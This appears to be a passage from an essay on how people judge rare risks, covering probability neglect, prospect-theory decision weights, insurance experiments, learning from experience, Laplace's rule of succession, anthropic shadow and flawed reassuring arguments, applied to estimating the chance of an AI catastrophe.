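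Pachur and colleagues then worked out which rule best fitted each student's choices. A second study used pleasant outcomes (extras at a holiday hotel) and replaced minimax with a rule based only on the best outcome.

| Study | Weighed by probability: money | Weighed by probability: emotional outcomes | Ignored probability: money | Ignored probability: emotional outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects, 40 students | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
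| Hotel extras, 80 students | 94% | 59% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects, 96 students | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |

In the last study, the students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. When choosing between money lotteries, they opened each kind of box about 5.5 times per choice. With side effects, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times and probability boxes 4.0 times. They looked at probabilities less, but still often enough to be aware of them. "Neglect" seems to mean that the probabilities had little influence on their choices, not that the students never considered them.

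The two explanations imply different remedies. If fear makes people give too much weight to a small probability, Pachur and colleagues reason, drawing attention away from that probability might help. If people have stopped using the probability, making it more prominent would help, for example with a chart that shows how few people in a thousand suffer the side effect.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, compared the explanations person by person, using 82 students who each made 44 choices of each kind. For money, a model with distorted decision weights best described almost everyone. For side effects, it described 29% of the students who saw only the side effects, minimax described 31%, and neither described the other 40%. So some people seem to ignore probability when an outcome is unpleasant enough, but many do something that neither theory captures.

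Suter and colleagues tested whether the students had trouble with the arithmetic rather than with their feelings. The side effects were described in words and the losses in numbers, and a percentage is harder to multiply by a fever than by 20 francs. Showing half the students the price they had put on each side effect made no significant difference. The researchers also found that people responded less to probability when a loss of money was upsetting than when it was not, but this is less conclusive because the upsetting losses were also much larger.

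All these choices were hypothetical, and the emotions were mild. On a scale from 1 to 10, the students in Suter and colleagues' study expected the side effects to upset them only slightly more than losing the equivalent amount of money (6.3 against 5.7). These results are therefore weak evidence of how people react to a possible catastrophe.

### Does a danger without an image move nobody?

If vivid dangers frighten people into acting, perhaps people fail to act on a danger they cannot picture because it does not frighten them. This would explain why people might neglect an unprecedented catastrophe, but it requires two further claims, that an outcome without an image arouses little feeling and that people who feel little give the danger less weight than it deserves.

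The first claim is plausible and has some support. At Harvard, a few gruesome words raised the average amount people would pay to eliminate the smaller cancer risk from $59 to $212. At Chicago, the vivid description raised the amounts overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. Sunstein also cites research comparing radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses. People saw nuclear waste as a greater threat and were more willing to act against it even when the risk was identical. But outrage at whoever produced the waste may explain that difference, rather than the vividness of the harm. None of these studies included an outcome that people could not picture at all.

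The experiments don't support the second claim, and in some ways they are evidence against it. The $20 penalty was the unemotional outcome, yet people offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of it, five times the expected loss. Students who read the plain description of cancer still offered an average of $59 or more to eliminate a one-in-a-million risk. People responded more to probability when the outcome was less emotional. If this were the only effect, people might judge an unprecedented danger with no frightening image more fairly than a vivid one.

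However, the researchers had told the participants about the risk and asked them to put a price on it. Outside the laboratory, people first have to notice a danger, and strong feeling may be what makes them notice it. Zeckhauser and Sunstein similarly describe people as insensitive to probability once a risk is on their minds, but expect them to give a risk too little weight when no relevant events come to mind. This expectation is based on availability, and their experiments do not test it.

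The claim that nobody acts on a danger they can't picture is therefore an extrapolation. Researchers could test it by giving people money to spend on reducing hazards from a long list, some vivid and some abstract, with the probability and size of each. If people skipped the abstract hazards without looking at their figures, but spent sensibly on them when asked about each one separately, the problem would be attention. If they spent too little even when asked directly, a lack of feeling might reduce the weight they give to a danger.

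### Vivid cases as a cure and as a cause of panic

Sunstein and Zeckhauser worry mainly about overreaction. During the sniper attacks around Washington, DC in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which both authors think almost certainly increased the drivers' risk of dying. They also discuss the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer, but the public reaction helped stop the construction of new nuclear plants in the United States for 30 years. The coal and oil plants built instead surely harmed people's health more.

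Zeckhauser and Sunstein call this tendency to do too much "action bias" and expect it to be strongest when officials can take credit for acting. Their examples fit probability neglect but do not prove it. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, came out in the same month as Three Mile Island, so people may have overestimated the probability of an accident instead of neglecting it. Hindsight also makes precautions look excessive. When letters containing anthrax killed several Americans in 2001, nobody knew how many more there would be, and Sunstein accepts that extensive precautions may have been justified.

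He makes a broader exception for cases in which nobody can assign a probability. It can then be reasonable to use minimax, which means comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the least bad. Doing this is usually a mistake for a danger with a known 1% chance, but not necessarily for one whose probability experts cannot agree on.

But Sunstein also thinks that emotion can correct neglect. A government that wants people to take a risk seriously should show them the worst that could happen instead of quoting statistics, as effective campaigns against smoking do. Some people were not cautious enough about Hurricane Sandy. Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, published afterwards in The New Republic, attributes such complacency to unrealistic optimism, memories of false alarms and a wish not to think about disaster. It recommends reminding people of cases that ended badly and directing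 their attention to the worst case.

An unprecedented danger has no past cases to remind people of, so only the image of the worst case is left. If Sunstein is right about how such images work, this one could make people more worried and more willing to pay for prevention without changing their estimate of the probability. A campaign could therefore succeed on two of the three measures, worry and action, without changing belief.

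Fear is also easier to create than to remove. Sunstein found no evidence that any strategy reliably calms people about a remote risk. Talking about it can raise concern even when most of what people hear is reassuring, perhaps because the discussion helps them picture the harm. He tentatively advises changing the subject and letting time pass.

A vivid image that makes people disregard probability will work as well for a trivial risk as for a serious one. Someone has to decide beforehand which risks to present this way, and the public's reaction can't show whether they chose well. Sunstein would leave much of that decision to specialists who compare costs and benefits and are somewhat insulated from public alarm. These specialists need an estimate of the probability, which is hardest to get when the event has never happened.

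## When do people treat a small probability as zero?

When people can pay to avoid a 1% chance of harm, some offer many times the expected loss, as with the electric shocks, and others offer nothing. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. They remarked that people find extreme probabilities hard to grasp, and so either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight, but they offered no rule for predicting which people would do.

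### A formula for decision weights

In prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed a formula for the weight w of a loss that has probability p:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The number δ controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If δ is 1, each weight equals its probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of δ was 0.69 for losses, and the matching figure for gains was 0.61. For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.9931, so:

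w(0.01) ≈ 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.040

People give a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. But they give likely losses too little weight, about 45% for a 50% chance and about 77% for a 90% chance.

These estimates came from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss is $4. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, the students avoided the gamble in 80% of their choices, but three of the 25 took the gamble more often than not.

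The students received a flat fee, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing as evidence that paying a flat fee made little difference. Students there could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and they still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

The formula cannot describe rounding to zero, because it gives every positive probability a positive weight. The exaggeration grows as the probability shrinks. A 0.1% chance gets about 8 times its proper weight, and a one-in-a-million chance about 72 times. But Tversky and Kahneman said only that the formula fitted reasonably well between 5% and 95%, a range that excludes even the 4% figure. They warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them completely, so it would be a mistake to use the formula to predict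 how people react to a one-in-a-million danger.

### Why do people leave rare losses uninsured?

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) reports a series of laboratory experiments in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. This is the opposite of what the 1992 formula implies.

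Three hypothetical risks show why. Each has an expected loss of $1, and an insurer offers to cover each for $1. Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that how bad a loss feels grows more slowly than its size, so losing $1,000 feels about 437 times as bad as losing $1 (1,000^0.88). The table shows how bad each risk feels, with a certain loss of $1 counted as 1.

| Risk | Badness, using the true probability | Badness, using the decision weight |
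|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing $10 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| 1% chance of losing $100 | 0.58 | 2.28 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $1,000 | 0.44 | 3.67 |

A $1 policy is attractive when the figure is above 1. Someone who used the decision weights would buy all three policies and would most want the one against the rarest loss.

Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations for why they found the opposite. One is that a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad. If people also use probabilities more or less correctly, as in the middle column, insurance becomes less attractive as the loss gets rarer and larger. The other explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. Only this second explanation involves rounding to zero. The prices people offer for insurance can help to distinguish the two, because people would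 still pay something under the first explanation but nothing if they had rounded the probability to zero. Theil reviewed later experiments and reported that they found a somewhat weaker preference for insuring against likely small losses.

A threshold would also help to explain why many drivers in the 1970s did not wear seat belts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argued that the chance of injury on any one trip may be too low to concern drivers, so those who think about one trip at a time have no reason to buckle up. If the chance of dying on a trip is 1 in 4 million and a person makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime, the lifetime risk is about 1%. A driver who ignores anything below 1 in 100,000 will dismiss the risk of each trip but not the lifetime risk, even though the lifetime risk is only the sum of the trip risks. Whether someone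 treats a danger as zero may therefore depend on the period they consider, such as the coming year or the coming century.

Slovic and colleagues based their argument partly on research showing that the probability of a hazard influences precautions more than the hazard's size does. This is almost the reverse of probability neglect. The two findings are compatible if people first decide whether a risk is worth thinking about, and picture the outcome only if they decide it is. These experiments did not test that conjecture.

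### Some people pay nothing and others pay too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of the loss ranging from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where individual bids formed two clusters. Some people bid nothing, and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. When McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, bids split in the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

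An average can hide such a split. Suppose ten people bid for insurance against an expected loss of 40 cents, and six bid nothing while four bid $1. The average bid is 40 cents, so the group looks sensible, although no one bid close to that. A single curve of decision weights has the same weakness, because it describes a typical person who may not exist.

The zero bids support the idea of a threshold. They are hard to explain by saying that large losses feel less than proportionally bad, since someone who felt that way would still have bid at least a few cents. Some people may have thought 4 or 40 cents wasn't worth the effort of working out a bid, but *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* makes this less likely. In its insurance experiment, which had large sums at stake and very small probabilities, many people still wanted to pay nothing and many others paid surprisingly large amounts.

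That experiment also compared exact probabilities with ambiguous ones. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing, and the rest offered more. Nobody knows the exact probability of an AI catastrophe, so if this result carries over, disagreement among experts might make people less likely to round the risk to zero. However, the researchers had told the people in the experiment that they faced a possible loss. In ordinary life, someone can use disagreement among experts as an excuse to stop thinking about the subject.

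People who know the odds do not usually seem to round a small probability to zero. Mankai, Marchand and Le (2024), in *Valuing Insurance Against Small Probability Risks*, pooled 38 studies and found that people offered to pay, on average, 87% of their expected loss for insurance. They offered more relative to the expected loss when researchers told them its probability, and also when the probability was very small. If most people ignored very small probabilities, their offers should have fallen sharply instead.

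Mankai and colleagues pooled the average offer from each study, so they could not see whether the people in a study had split into two groups. They also left out risks to health and life, and offers were higher in laboratory studies than in others. So a sizeable minority, or even a majority in some settings, could still be rounding small probabilities to zero.

It is also unclear what goes on in the mind of a person who offers nothing. Mankai and colleagues describe a way to divide up the gap between offer and expected loss, which Baillon and colleagues proposed in 2022:

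amount offered − expected loss = effect of beliefs + effect of how losses feel + effect of decision weights + everything else

A homeowner who offers nothing may believe that "it won't happen here", or may accept that the chance is 1% but ignore it when deciding. Telling people the correct figure would help only with the first error.

### Where a threshold might come from

*Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, and that people don't try when they expect the benefit to be too small to justify the effort. This could explain why people treat a small probability as zero even when they understand probability.

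Suppose a homeowner could lose $100,000 in an earthquake, and finding out how likely that is would take an afternoon they value at $50. They guess the chance is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which makes the expected loss $10 a year, so they don't look into it. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1,000 a year and insurance might be well worth buying, but the homeowner will not find this out. On this account, an insurer or regulator can lower the threshold by doing the research for people. This fits the finding that people offer more when they know the probability.

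If Kunreuther and Pauly are right that people ignore small probabilities because finding them out takes effort, the size of the possible loss should affect which ones they ignore. Someone who ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 will do so whether the loss is $100 or a whole city, but someone deciding whether to spend an afternoon on research should be more willing when more is at stake. People should therefore be less likely to ignore a potential catastrophe than an equally improbable nuisance, at least when knowing the probability would let them do something about it. An individual can insure a house against earthquakes but can do little alone to prevent an AI catastrophe, so even very large stakes may not make the research seem worthwhile.

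Search costs can't explain why people pay nothing in experiments that give them the exact probability for free. Kunreuther and Pauly may have identified one cause of neglect outside the laboratory while something else is at work inside it. Habit is a possible link, since people who routinely dismiss small risks to save effort might go on doing so when the effort is no longer needed. (Whether dismissing tiny probabilities can be rational is a separate question.)

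*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, describes the same split between people who round very small probabilities down to zero and people who greatly overweight them. It adds that worry lowers the threshold below which people dismiss a probability. If so, a frightened person would take seriously a probability that a calm person dismisses, even if both accept the same figure.

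### Learning about a risk from experience

Almost everyone in these experiments learned the odds from a description. Outside the laboratory, people more often learn about a risk by living with it, and Mankai and colleagues note that people who have never suffered a loss tend to want less insurance. Psychologists use the term "decisions from experience" for choices people make after sampling the outcomes themselves.

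*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two ways of learning. The researchers gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each press drew one outcome from that option. They could press as often as they liked for free before deciding which option to play for real money. Every student faced three of the six choices in the table, where outcomes are in points worth 2 cents each.

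| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

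The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and in every case the students who had sampled chose as though the rare outcome counted for less. In the third row, which is the closest to a rare disaster, 36% of the students who had read the odds risked the large loss, compared with 72% of those who had sampled.

The main reason may be that they had not seen much. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times in total, about seven times for each option, and 78% met the rare outcome less often than its probability would lead one to expect. If an event has probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is:

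(1 − p)^n

The chance of never seeing a 10% event in seven trials is 0.9^7, or 48%. For a 1% event in 50 trials, it is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A person needs roughly 3/p trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare event of probability p at least once, which is about 300 trials for a 1% event and 3,000 for a 0.1% event.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 in 14,000 children. Parents who look up the vaccine read about seizures, while most doctors have never seen one follow it. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen one. Doctors and parents may both know the statistic, but the doctors' experience makes the side effect seem remote to them, which may be one reason the two groups disagree about vaccination.

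Small samples can lead most people to dismiss a risk and a minority to exaggerate it, even if they all reason in the same way. After 50 trials of an event with a 1% chance of happening each time, about 60% of people have never seen it, 31% have seen it once, and 9% have seen it more than once. Someone who has seen it once and judges by that record will estimate its probability at 2%, twice the true figure. With a catastrophe that would strike the whole world at once, everyone shares the same history, so no minority has lived through the event and become more worried than the rest.

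### How much of the effect is bad luck in sampling?

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the difference between the two groups was due to sampling error from small samples, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. If this explained the whole difference, people who learn from experience would be giving sensible weight to a mistaken estimate of how likely rare events are, rather than giving those events too little weight.

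The original data give some support to this. In one choice, students could either lose 3 for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Twelve students had seen the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least as often as expected, six (46%) gambled, which is much closer to the 36% of students who gambled after reading the odds. But 13 people is a very small sample, and some of them had seen the loss more often than its true rate, which should have made them unusually cautious.

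Hertwig and colleagues also found that students' later draws predicted their final choices better than their earlier draws. They split each student's draws in half and used the average result of each half to predict the choice. The later half predicted 75% of choices correctly and the earlier half 59%. If people give more weight to recent draws, a rare event will usually have too little influence even in a long series, because it is unlikely to have happened recently. The insurance purchases that rose after a flood and then faded fit the same pattern.

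Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the gap, but some of the gap remained when there was almost no sampling error. There were also signs that people choosing between a safe option and a risky one weighted probabilities differently after sampling outcomes than after reading a description. Barron and Ursino likewise argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from people not having seen the rare event, and a smaller part from how they use what they have seen.

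All this research relies on a very simple task. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) points out that participants usually choose repeatedly between two options that produce only numbers. Real experience is messier, and people rarely know whether one year is an independent draw from the same distribution as the last. They also can't run 3,000 trials to learn how often a civilisation collapses.

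Whether competition between companies corrects such errors also depends on how often disasters happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition leaves firms little room to stay overconfident about accidents that are both frequent and severe. But a firm that ignores the risk of a rare disaster may outperform its more careful rivals for decades.

### Warnings after a run of safe experience

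If people dismiss a risk because they have not seen it happen, the obvious remedy is to warn them about it. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether the timing of the warning matters. Participants chose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents 99.9% of the time and took away $15 the other 0.1%. Some participants read a warning that stated the size and probability of the loss before they began. The others read it after 50 choices, along with a statement that it had been true from the start.

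Logically, the order should make no difference, since by the second half everyone had received the same warning and completed 50 trials. The safe trials were also very weak evidence against the warning, because a run of 50 is about 95% likely even if the warning is true. The same is true of fifty years without a disaster that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year.

In the first experiment, people who got the late warning pressed the risky button 19 percentage points more often in the second half than those who got the early one, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. People with the early warning had also pressed the risky button less and so seen its 13-cent payments less often, so Barron and colleagues ran a second experiment that showed everyone what both buttons would have paid. In the second half, people with the early warning chose the risky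 button 53% of the time and those with the late warning 80%. A third experiment held back any losses until the end, so that nobody experienced one while still choosing, and the figures were 46% and 71%. The differences in the second and third experiments were statistically significant.

People tend to repeat what they have been doing, which explains part of the effect. Barron and colleagues estimated that the different choices in the first half accounted for 10 to 30% of the overall effect. The rest came from people giving more weight to a warning when they received it first.

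The risky button had an expected value of about 11.5 cents a press, more than the safe one, so the people with the late warning came closer to maximising their expected earnings than the people with the early warning. But the two groups got identical information, so it is hard to defend how much its timing changed their choices. In a fifth experiment, people read a full description of both buttons and had no practice with either. Only 28% chose the risky button when they had to pick one for all 100 plays, and those who could divide the plays gave it 24%. Safe experience seems to have drawn people towards a gamble that most would have rejected from a description alone.

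Issuing the warning earlier may not be enough. In the fourth experiment, participants spent the first 50 trials watching the results of both buttons, without choosing or playing for money. The timing of the warning made no significant difference in this experiment. People warned at the start still chose the risky button 77% of the time once they could play for money, far more than the early-warned groups in the other experiments. An early warning appeared to work only if people were already making decisions when they received it.

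The same pattern appears with medicines, although the evidence is weaker. American regulators ordered a prominent safety warning on the stomach drug cisapride in 1995. According to a study that Barron and colleagues cite, use by new patients then fell by 17%, while use by existing patients rose by 2%. Existing patients may have relied on their own safe experience, but they also had better reasons to continue. They knew the drug helped them, and people who had reacted badly to it had probably already stopped.

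Any warning about an unprecedented danger is late in this sense, because the people who hear it have lived their whole lives without seeing the event, and everyday safe use of AI may add to that experience. But the experiments measured how often people pressed a button for an extra 3 cents, and all participants had read the exact odds. Barron and colleagues did not ask how likely people thought the loss was, so the late-warned participants may have doubted the 1 in 1,000 figure, or they may have believed it and pressed the button anyway.

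## How much does the lack of a precedent really tell us?

People who dismiss a possible disaster because it has never happened may be rounding a small probability to zero, or they may be reasoning well. A bridge that has carried lorries every day for forty years will probably carry the next one. The same argument is much weaker for a bridge that opened last week, or for a lorry ten times as heavy as any before it.

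### Zero events in n years

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced a formula, now known as the rule of succession, for estimating a probability from a short record. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If an event has never happened in n years, Laplace's rule puts its chance in the coming year at 1/(n + 2). After 50 years without a disaster, that is 1/52, or about 1.9%. Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a disaster and one without.

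Medical researchers often use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If a disaster has probability p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the calculation for a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered. The limit is the value of p at which a record with no cases would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

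(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The shortcut 3/n is accurate enough once n is above about 30.

| Years without the event | Laplace's estimate for next year | Upper limit, exact | Upper limit, 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Fifty quiet years are therefore compatible with a yearly chance of almost 6%. On Laplace's assumption, the chance of at least one disaster in the next m years, after n quiet ones, is m/(n + m + 1), so 50 quiet years still leave a chance of about 50% over the following 50. That seems far too high for most hazards. The problem is the formula's starting point, which gives a 50% chance of a disaster in the first year when there is no record at all. Laplace knew this, and after calculating that 5,000 years of sunrises give odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that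 the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that anyone who understands why it rises should be much more confident. The rule of three has a similar weakness. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can overstate how common unobserved side effects are.

A record without disasters is most useful for ruling out high probabilities. Suppose one person thinks a disaster has a 1 in 10 chance each year and another thinks 1 in 10,000. Fifty years without a disaster are about 190 times more likely if the second person is right, which should settle the disagreement. If the first person had said 1 in 1,000, those fifty years would barely favour the second person's estimate, and it would take more than 3,000 years without a disaster to favour it by 20 to 1.

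The lack of a precedent is also evidence only if people would have noticed the event. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Nobody could overlook an AI catastrophe that killed millions of people, but a gradual loss of control might go unnoticed at first.

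### When past years are not trials of the same thing

Both formulas assume that the chance is the same every year. For AI, the answer depends on which years one counts. Counting the 70 or so years since researchers founded the field at a Dartmouth College workshop in 1956, Laplace's formula gives a 1.4% chance for the next year. Counting only the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT gives 17%, and counting all 200,000 years of human existence gives 0.0005%. None of these figures deserves much trust, because the systems that worry people most are more capable than any in use during those years. If the relevant number of years is zero, Laplace's formula just gives its starting assumption of 50%.

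The upper limit can also be too low when a hazard grows. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every five years. There is about a 49% chance that no disaster happens in the first 50 years. If none did, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6% on the yearly chance, when the actual chance had already passed 10%.

People who disagree about AI mostly agree on what has happened so far. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Opposing speakers rarely differed about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI can't be controlled indefinitely,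 agreed on the state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the arguments they give may not be the reasons they hold their views. But if both sides expected no catastrophe by now, the lack of one is not strong evidence against either.

The lack of a precedent counts against anyone who thought existing AI was extremely dangerous, though less than one might expect. Someone who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 20% from the release of ChatGPT onwards would still have given a 41% chance of four years passing without one.

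### Could anyone remember an extinction?

Nobody can find an extinction in their own past, because it would have left nobody to find it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record of the worst natural disasters misleading. In their simplest model, a gigantic volcanic eruption happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives an eruption with probability Q. For people who exist afterwards, the chance that there was an eruption in their past is:

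PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which the probability of an eruption (P) is 0.5 and the probability that people survive it (Q) is 0.1. Out of 1,000 such planets, eruptions would hit 500 and leave survivors on 50, while the other 500 would escape. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is therefore 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. This error grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier. They conclude that history cannot support a confident estimate of the probability of an event that would certainly wipe out humanity.

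Ćirković and colleagues challenge a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any collider could produce in the near future, and have destroyed neither. Ćirković and colleagues answer that people could only have found themselves on a planet that survived. They prefer a method that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published in 2005, which relies on the Earth having formed fairly late compared with other planets. If events that destroy planets were common, people would be more likely to find themselves on a planet that formed early. This method puts the rate of the most extreme event, a collapse of the vacuum, below one in a billion per year.

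*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the selection effect makes no difference to the estimate. Thomas accepts that people who have survived for a long time should expect their past to contain fewer eruptions than the true probability implies. But he argues that their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel out.

A second kind of planet shows how. On this kind, the chance of an eruption in each period is only 1 in 11, and survival is as unlikely as before. Suppose people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. The probability of that exact history is:

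- dangerous planet: 0.5^22 × 0.1^2
- safer planet: (1/11)^2 × (10/11)^20 × 0.1^2

The last factor, the chance of surviving both eruptions, is the same on both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. The other factors make the history about 5,000 times more likely on the safer planet. Unless these people already had overwhelming reason to think their planet dangerous, they should conclude from their record that it is the safer one.

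The selection argument draws its intuitive appeal from cases such as a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet. It would be excellent evidence if the researcher had instead picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100. Thomas thinks humanity's position is closer to the second case. He imagines an observer on Mars, where nothing threatens life, who studies the Earth's history. She could have discovered that the Earth's people had died out, so when she learns that they haven't, she can reasonably infer that fatal eruptions are rare. Someone on Earth has the same facts and differs from her only in knowing that they are the one on Earth.

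Thomas expects some philosophers to object to one step, because they think that learning which person one is, out of everyone who might have existed, can change the probability one should give to events that affect how many people there are. On this view, the Martian's reasoning might not match ordinary reasoning about coin tosses. Thomas replies that everyday estimates of chance should not depend on such a bizarre question, which seems right. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, also concludes that the simple method is probably sound, though its author allows for a high chance of having missed something.

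This disagreement matters little for AI. Ćirković and colleagues themselves say that deep history is generally a poor guide to hazards that humans create. If Thomas is right, 200,000 years of survival are good evidence that natural disasters seldom wipe out a species like ours, but not evidence about machines that didn't exist during that time. The selection argument also doesn't apply to an AI catastrophe that leaves people alive but powerless, since they would be there to remember it.

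### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

Theory can sometimes show that a danger is remote when experience cannot. Physicists have argued from theory, for example, that colliders will not destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole.

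Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt such a figure directly. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance. The result is:

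P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's figure had been 10^−40 instead of one in a billion, the answer would still be about one in a million.

The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest checking separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, the model applies it properly, and the calculation is right. Even arithmetic goes wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

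In general, a flawed argument can overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but there is almost no room below one in a billion, so nearly any correction to that figure raises it. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion would reduce the problem. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the other figures stay the same, the probability of catastrophe falls to about two in a billion.

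The formula makes it hard to defend an extremely low estimate for AI. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but admits a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The sceptic's estimate should then be about 0.1%. The same reasoning also lowers very high estimates. Someone whose argument makes catastrophe 99% certain, but who allows a 20% chance of error and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should say about 81%. Physicists can say a good deal about what would have to be wrong for a collider to cause a disaster. With AI, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is hardly easier to estimate than the overall probability of catastrophe.

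### Ignoring tiny probabilities on purpose

Some philosophers defend rounding very small probabilities down to zero, though it is usually described as a mistake. Their main evidence is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, and each adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8 and so on). The expected winnings are therefore infinite, but almost nobody would pay even $100 to play.

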